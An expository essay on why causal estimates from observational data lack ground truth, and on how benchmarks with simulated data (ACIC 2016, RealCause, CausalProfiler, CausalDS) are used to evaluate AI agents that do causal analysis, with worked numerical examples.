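# Evaluating AI agents on observational causal analysis when the true effect is unknown

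## Why a causal estimate from real data cannot be marked right or wrong

Causal inference is the part of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, such as the effect of a drug on survival or of a job training course on later earnings. The most direct way to measure such an effect is an experiment in which a researcher assigns the treatment at random. Experiments are often impossible because they would cost too much or harm someone, so analysts use observational data instead, such as hospital records or customer logs. In observational data, no researcher assigned the treatment, so the people who got it may differ in other ways from the people who did not.

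Companies now give part of this work to AI agents, which are language models that plan an analysis, write and run the code for it, and report a result. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes one in use at Netflix. One of the questions that motivated it is how playing a Netflix game affects a member's chances of staying subscribed. If an agent answers that playing raises those chances by ten percentage points, there is no routine way to check the answer, as there is for most other work that agents do.

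### How evaluators usually test agents

Evaluations of AI agents usually compare the agent's output with something already known to be correct. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an evaluation as a task plus a grader, which is the logic that scores the result. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the agent gets a bug report from a real Python project and the grader runs the project's test suite. The fix counts only if the failing tests now pass and the others still do. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted changes that human programmers had already made to open-source projects, and METR ran the humans' tests on the agent's code. For a question of fact, such as a company's third-quarter revenue, the grader can match the answer against the known figure. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the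 grader checks the database for the reservation.

Answer keys of this sort can be faulty. Anthropic mentions tasks whose tests expected a script at a file path that the instructions never gave, so an agent could fail without doing anything wrong. But someone found that fault and could fix it because they could check the correct outcome.

Evaluation is harder when the agent's job is to improve a real-world outcome. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, consider a coding agent that changes a user interface to raise average engagement. Nobody directly observes whether engagement rose across all users, because an experiment gives only noisy samples. In place of the missing labels, they use accumulating statistical evidence to bound how many of the agent's decisions were correct. They also note that existing methods for combining a few true labels with many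 unlabelled cases don't apply here, because there are no true labels.

Even so, their agent is easier to evaluate than one that analyses observational data. More evidence from a sound experiment brings the evaluator closer to the truth, but more observational data may not, because of what a causal effect is.

### Two outcomes, one of them always missing

Take a single Netflix member. Write Y(1) for her outcome if she plays the game and Y(0) for her outcome if she does not, scoring 1 if she is still a subscriber at the end of the period and 0 if she has left. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes. The effect of the game on her is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0), which is 1 if the game keeps her, 0 if it changes nothing and −1 if it drives her away. The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the mean of that difference over everybody:

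ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

It is the share of members who would stay if all of them played, minus the share who would stay if none played.

A unit either receives a treatment or doesn't, so one of its two potential outcomes never happens. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference: nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland argues that we can infer the effect of flicking a light switch only because we accept that the room just before the flick shows how it would look now without it. If the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, the flick would be much weaker evidence.

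With people, the stand-in is rarely as good. *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient called Joyce, who gets the standard treatment and lives another four years. No record shows that she would have died after one year with the new surgery. At least half of the values needed to compute individual effects are missing in this way, however careful the record-keeping.

Statisticians get around this problem by estimating the average effect across people instead of the effect on each person. They use members who played to learn about Y(1) and members who did not to learn about Y(0). But E[Y(1)] is an average over all members, and the data contain only the average of Y(1) among those who chose to play. Holland points out that the two averages have no general reason to be equal. He calls the difference between the groups' average outcomes the *prima facie* causal effect, which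 may or may not equal the average causal effect.

### Two worlds with the same data

In a hypothetical example, a company has 20,000 members, of whom 10,000 played a game and 10,000 did not. Among the players, 90% stayed subscribed, compared with 80% of the non-players. The company recorded only whether each member played and whether they stayed.

In world A, the game causes the whole gap. Players and non-players were equally loyal to begin with. If the players had not played, 80% of them would have stayed, and if the non-players had played, 90% would have stayed. The ATE is 10 percentage points.

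In world B the game does nothing at all. There are two sorts of member, enthusiasts and the rest, and the company has no column for which is which. Enthusiasts stay at a rate of 95% whether or not they play, and the others at 75%. But enthusiasts like trying new things, so they make up 75% of the players and only 25% of the non-players. The ATE is zero. The retention rates come out as follows:

- Players: 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 75% = 71.25% + 18.75% = 90%
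- Non-players: 0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 75% = 23.75% + 56.25% = 80%

The same thing in counts of people:

| Members who stay | Players | Non-players |
|---|---|---|
| World A, everyone | 9,000 of 10,000 | 8,000 of 10,000 |
| World B, enthusiasts | 7,125 of 7,500 | 2,375 of 2,500 |
| World B, others | 1,875 of 2,500 | 5,625 of 7,500 |
| World B, everyone | 9,000 of 10,000 | 8,000 of 10,000 |

The company's file contains only the "everyone" rows, which are identical in worlds A and B. An agent that reports an effect of ten points from this file is right in world A and wrong in world B, even though it did the same work in both. A grader with the file and all of the agent's code could not tell whether the estimate was right either.

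Holland has a formula that separates the two cases. He derives it for an effect that is the same for every unit; if effects vary, it still holds with the average effect on the treated in place of the common one:

observed gap = effect + (what the treated would have done untreated − what the untreated did)

In world A this equation reads 10 = 10 + (80 − 80), and in world B it reads 10 = 0 + (90 − 80). The data determine the left-hand side, but dividing it between the two terms on the right requires knowing how players would have done without the game, which the data don't record.

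Other divisions are possible too, including one in which the game lowers retention. Suppose that without the game 98% of enthusiasts and 74% of the others would stay, that the game lowers both rates by 5 percentage points, and that enthusiasts make up 87.5% of players and 25% of non-players. The retention rates are again 90% for players and 80% for non-players. In *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes*, Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024) warn that if a medical analysis misses something that affects both treatment and outcome, the estimate can have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size.

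Without any assumptions, the data only bound the ATE. The lower bound is the case least favourable to the game, in which every non-player would have left had they played and every player would have stayed without playing. The ATE is then 45% − 90%, or −45 points. The opposite case gives the upper bound, 95% − 40%, or +55 points. Even with 20,000 complete records, the range is 100 points wide, and zero is well inside it.

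### What more data and better predictions can't fix

Collecting more data does not solve this problem. With 10,000 members in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 9 to 11 points, and with ten million in each group it runs from about 9.97 to 10.03. The intervals are the same in both worlds, so in world B the extra data only make the wrong answer more precise. Titiunik (2015), in *Can Big Data Solve the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference?*, makes the general point that no number of additional observations removes the bias from an omitted variable.

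Adding columns to a dataset is more likely to help than adding rows. If the company had recorded enthusiasm, an agent could have compared enthusiasts with enthusiasts and found no effect. But the agent could not tell from the data alone whether it needed other columns too. Titiunik's example is the electoral advantage that sitting members of the US Congress have, as distinct from their quality as candidates. A dataset with every politician's speeches, text messages and travel history would still not record how each one kisses babies at rallies, and without a theory or a research design, an analyst cannot tell when to stop adding columns. Controlling for variables that the treatment affected can also bias the estimate, so an analyst has to leave them out. Dominici, Bargagli-Stoffi and Mealli (2020) likewise emphasize the quality of the data, the design and the assumptions, and not necessarily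 the quantity of data.

A more sophisticated estimator can't distinguish world A from world B, because it computes its number from the file, and the file is the same in both worlds.

Machine learning researchers normally check a model by fitting it on part of the data and scoring its predictions on the rest. In the example, the best possible model predicts a 90% chance of staying for players and 80% for non-players, and it gets the same held-out score in both worlds. The 10-percentage-point difference between those predictions is the true effect in world A but is spurious in world B.

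A model that predicts outcomes better can give a worse causal estimate, even when the analyst has recorded everything relevant. Doutreligne and Varoquaux (2023), in *How to select predictive models for causal inference?*, simulated patients whose risk of death depends on their general health and on a treatment that helps mainly the sickest. Few of the sickest patients go untreated. A random forest, a flexible machine-learning model, predicted deaths better overall than a linear model but gave a worse estimate of the treatment's effect. Its errors were concentrated among the sickest patients, because the data contained few untreated examples of them. These errors hardly affect the prediction score, but the causal estimate needs a good prediction for each patient both with and without treatment. The linear model did not match the true shape of the relationship, but it extrapolated better to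 the sickest patients without treatment.

The same paper compares ordinary prediction error with causal error. The prediction error is the mean of (Y − f(X, T))², where f is the model, X the patient's characteristics and T the treatment actually given; every term is in the data. The causal error is the mean of (τ(X) − τ̂(X))², where τ(X) is the true effect for patients with those characteristics and τ̂(X) the estimate. Nobody can compute this on real data because τ is unknown. Doutreligne and Varoquaux recommend a substitute called the R-risk, which corrects the prediction error for differences between treated and untreated patients, and in their simulations it was a good guide to choosing a model. But the R-risk is still calculated from recorded data, so in the game it would favour ten points in either world.

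There is some evidence of the same gap in agents. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used simulated systems with randomly drawn causal links, so that an agent could not rely on background knowledge. On six-variable systems that it could only observe, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-high solved 92% of the tasks, but its reconstruction of the causal links scored 0.471 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both invented and missed links. These figures come from one model in one artificial setting, and recovering a whole set of links differs from estimating one effect. I take them to show only that an agent can get the answers it is scored on without having the causal structure right. The experimenters could see this only because they had generated the structure themselves.

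Prediction can test causal claims in one situation, when a model covers many causal questions and experiments can answer some of them. *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models* (2021) contrasts a model of which yeast genes affect which others with a model of the effect of smoking on lung cancer. Experimenters can measure the effects of some genes and score the yeast model on those. The smoking model covers only one question, so an experiment that answered it would make the model unnecessary. The question about the game and retention looks much more like the smoking question.

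### What the analyst has to assume

The data alone cannot determine the effect, so the analyst has to add an assumption. The usual one is unconfoundedness, written (Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ T | X, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics X, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. It holds if X includes every confounder, meaning every variable that influences both treatment and outcome. In world B, the assumption fails because enthusiasm is a confounder and the file omits it, but the analyst cannot tell this from the file.

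Identification is the argument that, under stated assumptions, the data determine the effect uniquely. Estimation is the computation that follows, using a finite sample and a particular method. Feuerriegel and colleagues stress that identification must come first, because without it even infinite data leave the estimate biased. The software gives no warning of this. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that methods that fit causal models to real data will return an answer for an unidentified effect just as if a unique answer existed.

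If the company adds the missing column to world B, unconfoundedness holds, so the effect can be identified by taking the gap between players and non-players within each type of member and averaging over types. Half the members are enthusiasts, so the effect is 0.5 × (95 − 95) + 0.5 × (75 − 75) = 0.

The propensity score, e(x) = P(T = 1 | X = x), is the probability that a unit with characteristics x gets the treatment. Here it is 75% for enthusiasts and 25% for the rest. Dividing each person's outcome by the probability of the choice they made corrects for the different shares of enthusiasts among players and non-players. Among the players, 7,125 enthusiasts and 1,875 others stayed, so the weighted total is 7,125/0.75 + 1,875/0.25 = 17,000 out of 20,000, or 85%. The same calculation gives 85% for the non-players.

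Overlap requires this probability to be strictly between 0 and 1 for every kind of unit, so that both groups contain comparable people. If every enthusiast played the game, there would be no enthusiasts who didn't play to compare them with. Unlike unconfoundedness, an analyst can check overlap in the data, at least for the recorded characteristics.

An agent's estimate can therefore go wrong in either identification or estimation. A reviewer can find an estimation error by redoing the calculation, but an identification error may leave no trace in the data file, so a flawless calculation can still return ten points in world B.

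### What can stand in for the missing answer

*Evaluation Methods and Measures for Causal Learning Algorithms* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) calls the unknown true effect the primary obstacle to evaluation on observational data, and most of the procedures it surveys get a known effect from another source. The simplest is to generate the data with a program, whose writer knows the effect and can check the agent's arithmetic against it. A harder version gives the variables names and a story, and the agent has to work out from their meaning which ones to adjust for. For a few real datasets, a randomized experiment provides the answer. Where no experiment exists, an evaluator can use a published study as the answer key, although the researchers, like the agent, usually could not see what would have happened to each subject under the other treatment.

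Evaluators can also give many analysts the same question and see whether they agree, though on the game data they might all agree on ten points in either world. The remaining evidence concerns the agent's work more than its estimate, and comes from audits of how the agent reached its result, other models that search its record for errors, and people who read what it left behind.

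## Simulated data: testing the arithmetic against known effects

Worlds A and B in the game example had known effects because someone chose those effects. In a simulated benchmark, a programmer likewise decides what the treatment does, generates data accordingly, and gives the agent only the data that a real company or hospital would have recorded.

### Building a dataset with a known effect

Suppose a programmer wants to simulate the effect of a Netflix game on viewing time.

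1. Create the covariates. Half the members watch 4 hours a week and half watch 10.
2. Write a rule for the treatment. Light viewers play the game with probability 1/3, heavy viewers with probability 2/3.
3. Write a rule for the outcome. Over the next fortnight, a member who doesn't play watches twice her weekly hours, and playing adds 3 hours. (A realistic rule would also add random noise.)
4. Compute both potential outcomes for every member.
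5. Draw who plays, keep the outcome that goes with the draw, and delete the other.

| Member | Weekly hours before | Y(0) | Y(1) | Played? | Outcome in the agent's file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 | No | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 | No | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 11 | Yes | 11 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 23 | No | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 23 | Yes | 23 |
| 6 | 10 | 20 | 23 | Yes | 23 |

In the agent's file, players average 19 hours and non-players 12, so an agent that subtracts one average from the other will report an effect of 7 hours. An agent that compares players with non-players separately among light and heavy viewers will report the correct effect, 3 hours. The programmer can mark both answers because she still has the Y(0) and Y(1) columns.

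Benchmarks differ in how much of the data the programmer invents. Synthetic data are entirely invented, including the covariates. Semi-synthetic data keep real covariates, with their natural correlations and odd distributions, but simulate the outcome and often the treatment. A widely used example, with 747 infants and 25 covariates, is based on the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomized trial of help for premature babies. It leaves out some of the treated infants so that the treated and control groups no longer match, and generates the outcomes by formula.

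The treatment and outcome rules in such data are still invented. *RealCause* (Neal, Huang and Raghupathi, 2020) learns them from a real dataset instead. It trains neural networks to reproduce how likely each kind of person is to get the treatment and how their outcomes are distributed with and without it. To generate new data, it draws real covariates and uses the networks to produce treatments and outcomes. The effect in the generated data is known because the outcome network can be run with and without treatment for the same person.

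RealCause also has three settings for making variants of a dataset. One changes overlap, by moving each person's probability of treatment p towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer:

p′ = βp + (1 − β) · 1[p ≥ 0.5]

The last term is 1 if p is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. At β = 1 p stays the same, at β = 0.5 a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.85, and at β = 0 the covariates fully determine who gets treated. The other two settings control how much the effect varies between people and how large it is.

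Neal and colleagues used statistical tests to check whether generated records could be told apart from real ones, and the reported tests on single variables found no significant difference. They warn that such tests lose power when there are many covariates. No such test can show whether the generated data have the same true effect as the real data, because the tests compare only recorded variables. If RealCause were fitted to the game file from world B, its generated data would look exactly like the real data but have a true effect of ten points instead of zero. Such data are suitable for testing whether an agent can compute an effect when the file holds all the confounders, which is RealCause's purpose, but not for learning the effect in the original data.

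The fit can be unreliable too. Poinsot and colleagues retrained RealCause on IHDP data, where they could compare the generator's effect with the true one. With the original settings, they reproduced the published error of 0.17 on a true effect of 4.02. Changing only the random seed gave errors of up to 1.77, and using a different one of the 100 simulated versions of IHDP gave errors of up to 9.45. The ranking of estimation methods also changed, and one that came first under one seed could come near the bottom under another.

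A newer approach gets the rules from a language model. Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, draw a diagram of which variables affect which, write each variable as a sentence with a blank, and have the model fill the blank given only the sentences for that variable's causes. In their toy example, the model is given a friend's name and today's weather and then completes "my marathon time will" with "improve" or "worsen". The experimenter doesn't have to write equations and can still set the treatment each way and see both outcomes. Bynum and Cho used the method to make thousands of datasets, on which even the best estimation methods estimated individual effects poorly.

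### Scoring an estimate and its interval

Once the true effect τ is available, the usual score for the estimates τ̂ is the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √(mean of (τ̂ − τ)² over the datasets)

Squaring makes large errors count for more. Four errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9 average 3, but their RMSE is about 4.6.

An analyst should also report how uncertain the estimate is, usually as a 95% confidence interval. Coverage is the share of datasets in which the interval contains the true effect, and it should be close to 95%. Coverage alone is easy to satisfy, since an interval from minus a billion to plus a billion nearly always contains the truth. The interval score deals with this by adding a penalty for misses to the width of the interval. For a 95% interval from l to u it is:

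score = (u − l) + 40 × (the distance by which τ falls outside the interval)

An interval's score is its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true effect, and lower scores are better. If the true effect is 4, an interval from 3 to 5 scores 2. An interval from 4.2 to 4.6 is narrower but misses by 0.2, so it scores 0.4 + 40 × 0.2 = 8.4. An interval from −50 to 50 contains the true effect but scores 100 because of its width. The factor of 40 is 2 divided by 0.05, the miss rate of a 95% interval. With this factor, an analyst gets the best expected score by reporting the 95% interval she actually believes.

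### The 2016 competition

The best-known public test of this kind comes from the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference. In *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference*, its organisers, Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2017), objected that someone who invents a method usually also designs the simulation that tests it, knows how to tune it better than its rivals, and may not publish a comparison in which it does worse. The organisers therefore wrote the simulations and let other people submit the methods. In *Comment on "Automated Versus Do-It-Yourself Methods for Causal Inference"*, Gruber and van der Laan (2019) credited them with creating a level playing field for methods that their developers had specified in advance.

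The covariates came from a real study of pregnant women and their children that ran from 1959 to 1974. The organisers picked 58 variables on 4,802 people that a researcher might use to study the effect of birth weight on IQ, then simulated the treatment and the outcome. They wrote 77 generating processes that differed in the share of people treated, the overlap between the groups, how curved the relationships were and how much the effect varied. They drew 100 datasets from each process, for a total of 7,700. Entrants estimated the average effect on the people who got the treatment. The most consistent finding was that methods that model the outcome flexibly did better than those that don't.

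Every 2016 dataset satisfies unconfoundedness, and the entrants knew this. The organisers explain that with hidden confounding, they would have had to either invent a scientific theory for entrants to guess or use a real one, which would have favoured teams who knew it. The data therefore test estimation but not identification, and entrants did not have to work out what a column meant or whether it belonged in the analysis.

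### Netflix's tests with and without a scaffold

Chou and colleagues first ran oci-agent, the Netflix workflow, on 231 of these datasets, three from each generating process, and compared it with 44 methods from the competition. The organisers' paper lists only 30 methods, but the organisers later added more of their own, which may explain part of the difference. The workflow's RMSE was low compared with the other methods, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect in about 95% of datasets. With 231 datasets, that coverage estimate is accurate to within about three percentage points.

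However, the estimates came from a notebook template that fits the same kind of estimator each time. A good score is therefore mostly evidence that Netflix's template works, and doesn't show what a language model contributes.

A second test comes closer to that. On ten randomly chosen datasets, Chou and colleagues kept the analysis plan and the model (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6) the same and changed only what they gave the model to work with, in five levels. At the fourth level, they told it to use double machine learning, which uses flexible models to predict both the treatment and the outcome from the covariates, then estimates the effect from what those predictions leave unexplained.

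| Level | What the model got besides the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | A few sample rows and the location of the data file, but no way to run code | Answers uncorrelated with the true effects |
| Prompt and data | The whole dataset pasted into the prompt | Less accurate than the full scaffold, with worse intervals |
| Code | Freedom to write and run Python with any estimator | Less accurate than the full scaffold, with worse intervals |
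| Code and double machine learning | The same, plus an instruction to use that method | Less accurate than the full scaffold, with worse intervals |
| Full scaffold | The oci-agent notebook workflow | Recovered the truth in nine of ten datasets; lowest RMSE and best interval score |

The contrast between the top and bottom rows is the most striking but the least informative, because a statistician who couldn't open the file would be guessing too. It is useful as a check on contamination, which is when a test's data or answers have got into a model's training material. Contamination was a real possibility because the organisers published their full simulation code, but a model that had memorised the effects should have done better than chance.

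At both of the last two levels, the model can run code and knows which family of methods to use. The scaffold still did better, presumably because it uses tested code instead of code written on the spot and has fixed rules for handling people who have no comparable counterparts in the data. However, ten datasets is a small sample. If "recovered" means that the interval contained the true effect, an agent whose intervals have a true coverage of only 70% would still recover the effect in nine or ten of the ten datasets about 15% of the time.

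### Twenty scripts from one model

A larger study of the same competition points to the same explanation. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same instructions as the human entrants and asked it 20 separate times for a script. They ran the scripts on all 7,700 datasets and scored the estimates against the known effects. Two of the four authors had helped organise the competition.

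Three scripts crashed. Eight used a published R package, grf, which fits causal forests (collections of decision trees built to estimate treatment effects), and their RMSE was comparable to that of the middle-ranking human entries. The other nine coded a propensity-weighting method from scratch, and five of those produced badly wrong estimates. The two worst had an RMSE of more than 100 billion standard deviations of the outcome, on a scale where an effect of 0.8 would count as large. No script matched the best human entries, and nearly all of them gave intervals that missed the true effect too often. One exception had intervals that contained the true effect close to 95% of the time, but they were tens of billions of standard deviations wide.

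An evaluator can't tell from RMSE alone whether an agent is always somewhat wrong or occasionally absurd. A script that was off by 270 standard deviations on one dataset and perfect on the other 7,699 would have an RMSE of about 3.1. One of the five bad scripts did have an RMSE of 3.07, but its average error, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative, was −2.8. Those figures are so close in size that its estimates must have been too low by a similar amount on nearly every dataset. Another script had an RMSE of 1,160 but an average error of only 4.79, so huge errors in both directions must have mostly cancelled out. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent fails needs both numbers, and preferably the whole list of errors.

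Perrett and colleagues conclude that the model is not equivalent to human experts and, more importantly for them, not reliable. The second conclusion seems well supported for this model on this task, but it is less clear how far it applies to agents. Codex wrote its scripts from the instructions alone, as the human entrants had, whereas an agent with the data could run its script, see an estimate of a hundred billion and look for the mistake. Perrett and colleagues consider a related objection, that better prompting or a scaffold would help, and reply that the expertise would then belong to the person who supplied it. That is a fair argument about whether models can replace statisticians, but a company deciding whether to use an agent with a scaffold has little reason to care whose expertise it is. The two studies agree on that practical question, since the model did better in both when it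 called tested code.

### When guessing zero wins

The scaffold did worse in one comparison, which used data simulated for the 2018 conference. The organisers modelled the data on an experiment that taught some students within each school that intelligence can grow. They made the programme's effect vary between students, partly by lowering it by 0.08 in three of the 15 categories of a student covariate. Chou and colleagues used this part of the variation. They asked for the difference in effect between one reference category and each of the other 14, so the right answers were −0.08 for three categories and zero for eleven.

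| | Scaffolded agent | Prompt-only model |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.103 | 0.059 |
| Correlation with the true differences | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Intervals containing the truth | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Average interval width | 0.321 | 0.218 |

The model that had not analysed the data (labelled Claude Sonnet 5 in the results) did clearly better by RMSE. Chou and colleagues explain that it guessed values near zero, and that zero is hard to beat when the true differences are this small. Answering exactly zero all 14 times would give an RMSE of 0.08 × √(3/14), or about 0.037, which is lower than either model's.

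Because the data were limited, the scaffolded agent's estimates scattered around the truth by about 0.10, while the true differences varied by only about 0.03. A guesser adds little noise and misses only that small variation, so it gets the lower RMSE. The coverage figures aren't informative either, because the scaffolded agent's intervals were about four times as wide as the effect it was looking for, and most of them would have contained both zero and −0.08.

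These data can't really separate a careful analyst from a guesser, whichever metric is used. With noise of that size, even a sound analysis could expect a correlation of only about 0.3, so 0.39 is as good as anyone could hope for. But with 14 points, a correlation of 0.39 turns up by chance fairly often. An evaluator can check for this problem beforehand by scoring a constant answer of zero. If the constant does well, the benchmark needs more data or larger effects.

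Chou and colleagues simulated a harder dataset, in which students are grouped by school. A student's characteristics and her school both affect whether she gets the treatment and how well she does. An analyst has to adjust for the characteristics and also compare students within the same school, since either step alone gives a biased answer. On these data, the prompt-only answers were badly biased, while the scaffolded agent recovered the true effects and had the best RMSE and interval score of the five levels.

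### Does the designer decide who wins?

Netflix wrote that test after the public one had failed to show its agent's advantage. It went further in testing another feature of oci-agent, which estimates the effects of several treatments at once. The estimator assumes that each treatment adds a constant effect to some unknown function of the covariates, and for continuous outcomes Netflix generated the test data from exactly that model. The scaffolded agent again outperformed the other four levels. The code is public and Netflix did nothing underhand, but a test whose data obey the estimator's assumptions can't show how the agent performs on real data that violate them.

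The formula a designer chooses for simulating outcomes can strongly affect which estimator performs best. Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, asked why a neural network called TARNet kept outperforming causal forests on the IHDP data. TARNet predicts each infant's outcome with and without treatment and subtracts one from the other, while a causal forest estimates the effect directly. In the usual IHDP formula, the untreated outcome rises exponentially with the covariates and the treated outcome rises linearly. The effect is the difference between them, a complicated curve, so estimating it directly has no advantage.

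Curth and van der Schaar then added the exponential curve to the treated outcome as well, so it cancels when one outcome is subtracted from the other, and the effect becomes linear. The infants, their covariates and their treatments stayed the same. On the new data, the causal forest did best throughout, and neural networks no longer had a clear advantage over forests.

They found a second problem in how researchers average the scores. The spread of the effect between infants ranged from 0.04 to 51.51 across the 100 simulated versions of IHDP, so the few versions with a very large spread dominated the average RMSE. The average hid the fact that forests did better than neural networks in the versions with little spread.

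Poinsot and colleagues, drawing on Gentzel and colleagues (2019), describe two ways simulated data can mislead. Researchers tend to design data with their own method in mind, even unintentionally. They also can only include complications they know how to model, so every simulation leaves out the ones nobody has thought of. Using real covariates doesn't remove either problem, because someone still has to write the rules that generate the outcome.

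Poinsot and colleagues nevertheless defend simulation. They object to testing a method on a few hand-picked datasets that satisfy all its assumptions, and they propose randomly generating many more datasets under conditions that the researcher states openly and deliberately varies. Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2019), who organised the 2016 competition, had drawn a similar lesson. In *Rejoinder*, they answered their critics by treating the competition's limitations as an opportunity for later competitions.

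Several of the same researchers then built a tool for this, *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025). The user describes a class of datasets, called a Space of Interest, rather than picking one. The description covers how many variables there are, how densely they are connected, what share of them are hidden, what kind of equations relate them, and how many records to generate. The program randomly samples a causal diagram and matching equations from that class, generates data, picks a causal question, and computes the answer by intervening in the simulated system. It repeats this hundreds of times.

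They tried it on four methods for estimating average effects. DCM had the lowest average error when the equations were linear (0.15, against 0.42 or more for the others), though its worst single error was about 34. When small neural networks replaced the linear equations, DCM had the highest error. VACA did best on those data, but it had crashed on 53% of the questions in the linear setting. The ranking still depends on the designer's choices, as the critics say, but anyone can now see those choices and change them.

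Random generation answers the first complaint better than the second. It makes it harder to favour a method by accident, but the program still draws only from the kinds of equation its developers wrote. Panayiotou and colleagues prove that every dataset in the chosen class has some chance of appearing if the rules for categorical variables are flexible enough, though they add that the chance may be tiny. Linear systems, for example, are unlikely to appear unless the researcher asks for them.

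They also acknowledge that results may not carry over to real data, and that a real dataset does not contain enough information to determine which class it belongs to. This kind of test could show how far an agent's estimates go wrong when a tenth or a third of the variables are hidden, which the 2016 data cannot show. But to apply the result to the game, the evaluator would have to know what share of the relevant variables the company's file leaves out.

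## Simulated data with stories: testing whether agents understand the variables

In the 2016 competition, every column was safe to adjust for, so nobody had to work out what any of them meant. An analyst at a real company has to decide which columns to adjust for, based on what each one measures and when the company recorded it. Semantic understanding here means being able to tell from a variable's meaning and timing what part it plays in the causal question.

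The analyst should adjust for a confounder, such as enthusiasm in world B. An instrument influences the treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. If Netflix advertised the game to randomly chosen members, the advert would be an instrument. Adjusting for it wouldn't help, and could worsen the bias from a hidden confounder, because it removes random variation in who plays. A bad control is a variable that biases the estimate if the analyst adjusts for it, often because the treatment affects it.

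### The same numbers with two right answers

Suppose a company's players and non-players were alike to begin with, and a column records whether each member watched a lot or a little in the month after the game came out. Playing raises the share who watch a lot from 30% to 70%. Watching a lot makes a member 10 percentage points more likely to stay subscribed, and playing adds another 2 points regardless of how much the member watches.

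| | Players | Non-players |
|---|---|---|
| Watched a little | 30% of the group, 82% stay | 70% of the group, 80% stay |
| Watched a lot | 70% of the group, 92% stay | 30% of the group, 90% stay |
| Everyone | 89% stay | 83% stay |

The game raises retention by 6 percentage points. Two of these are direct, and the other four come through later viewing, because the game increases the share of members who watch a lot by 40 points and watching a lot raises retention by 10 points (0.4 × 10 = 4). An agent that adjusts for later viewing compares 82% with 80% among members who watch little, and 92% with 90% among those who watch a lot. It therefore reports only the direct effect of 2 points and misses the 4 points that come through viewing.

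Suppose instead that the column covers the month before the game came out. The game can't have affected viewing that had already happened. Heavy viewers were more likely to play and to stay, so earlier viewing is a confounder. If it is the only one, the right answer is 2 points, not 6.

Every number in the table is the same in both cases. An analyst knows to leave out a column called "watch hours, month after" and to adjust for one called "watch hours, month before". If the column is called x17, she can only guess which to do. Here the column's name gives her the information she needs, whereas Worlds A and B differed in something the company had never recorded.

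### How CausalDS builds a scene

Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, built a benchmark in which agents have to interpret the variables as well as analyse the data. They generate each test case, or scene, in five steps:

1. A program samples a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. It starts from a standard pattern, such as a confounder or an instrument, and sometimes attaches one or two more.
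2. A language model chooses a setting and gives each variable a realistic name. A model acting as auditor checks that every arrow is plausible and that the names don't suggest arrows the graph lacks. If it finds a fault, the naming model tries again.
3. A model writes a story about the variables. Another check compares the story with the graph, and the writer has to revise it if a variable or an arrow is missing or an arrow points the wrong way.
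4. The program generates a data table from equations that follow the graph. In harder versions, it replaces some variables with several noisy measurements of each and supplies the true values for only a small share of the rows.
5. The program computes the correct answers from the graph and the equations. It also determines whether the effect is identifiable. If not, the agent gets credit only for declining to answer.

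In the first batch, 744 of 895 attempts produced a usable scene, and 146 of the 151 failures came at the step of naming the variables.

The agent gets the story, the data and a question, but doesn't see the graph or the equations. It can write and run code, and has no network access. Since the program can generate a new exam at any time, an agent can't have memorised the answers.

### The irrigation scene

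In one scene, farmers in a dry region can get a subsidy for irrigating their land. A farm irrigates if the subsidy is large enough and its subsoil lets water through. Irrigation disturbs the topsoil and increases erosion. Permeable subsoil also reduces erosion directly, because less water runs off the surface. The agent learns from the story that nobody has recorded permeability.

The agent must say which recorded variables an analyst must leave out when adjusting to estimate the average effect of irrigation on erosion. It can also answer that no adjustment works but the effect is identifiable some other way, or that the effect isn't identifiable at all, which is the correct answer.

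The subsidy makes this easy to get wrong, because it is an instrument. To see how far an instrument can go, suppose that 60% of farms have permeable soil and irrigate only if they get the subsidy, and that the other 40% never irrigate. If erosion is 1.2 tons per hectare higher on average with the subsidy than without it, the whole increase comes from the 60%, so the effect on those farms is 1.2 / 0.6 = 2 tons. The average effect over all farms is:

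ATE = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × n

Here n is the effect irrigation would have on impermeable soil. No farm with impermeable soil irrigates, so the data contain no information about n. The ATE is 1.2 tons if n is 0 and 3.2 tons if n is 5.

Seven of the twelve agents answered in all three of their attempts that the effect was identifiable some other way. Leban and colleagues looked at how six agents had reasoned. All six had the right graph and saw that no adjustment would work, and they differed only on whether the subsidy solved the problem:

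- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 assumed a linear relationship that isn't in the story.
- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also started out by trusting the instrument, then noticed that the all-or-nothing rule for irrigating rules out a linear model, and changed its answer.
- Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, worked out that an instrument may not give the average effect for everyone. It still gave the wrong answer, because it guessed that the question came from a course with a simpler answer key.

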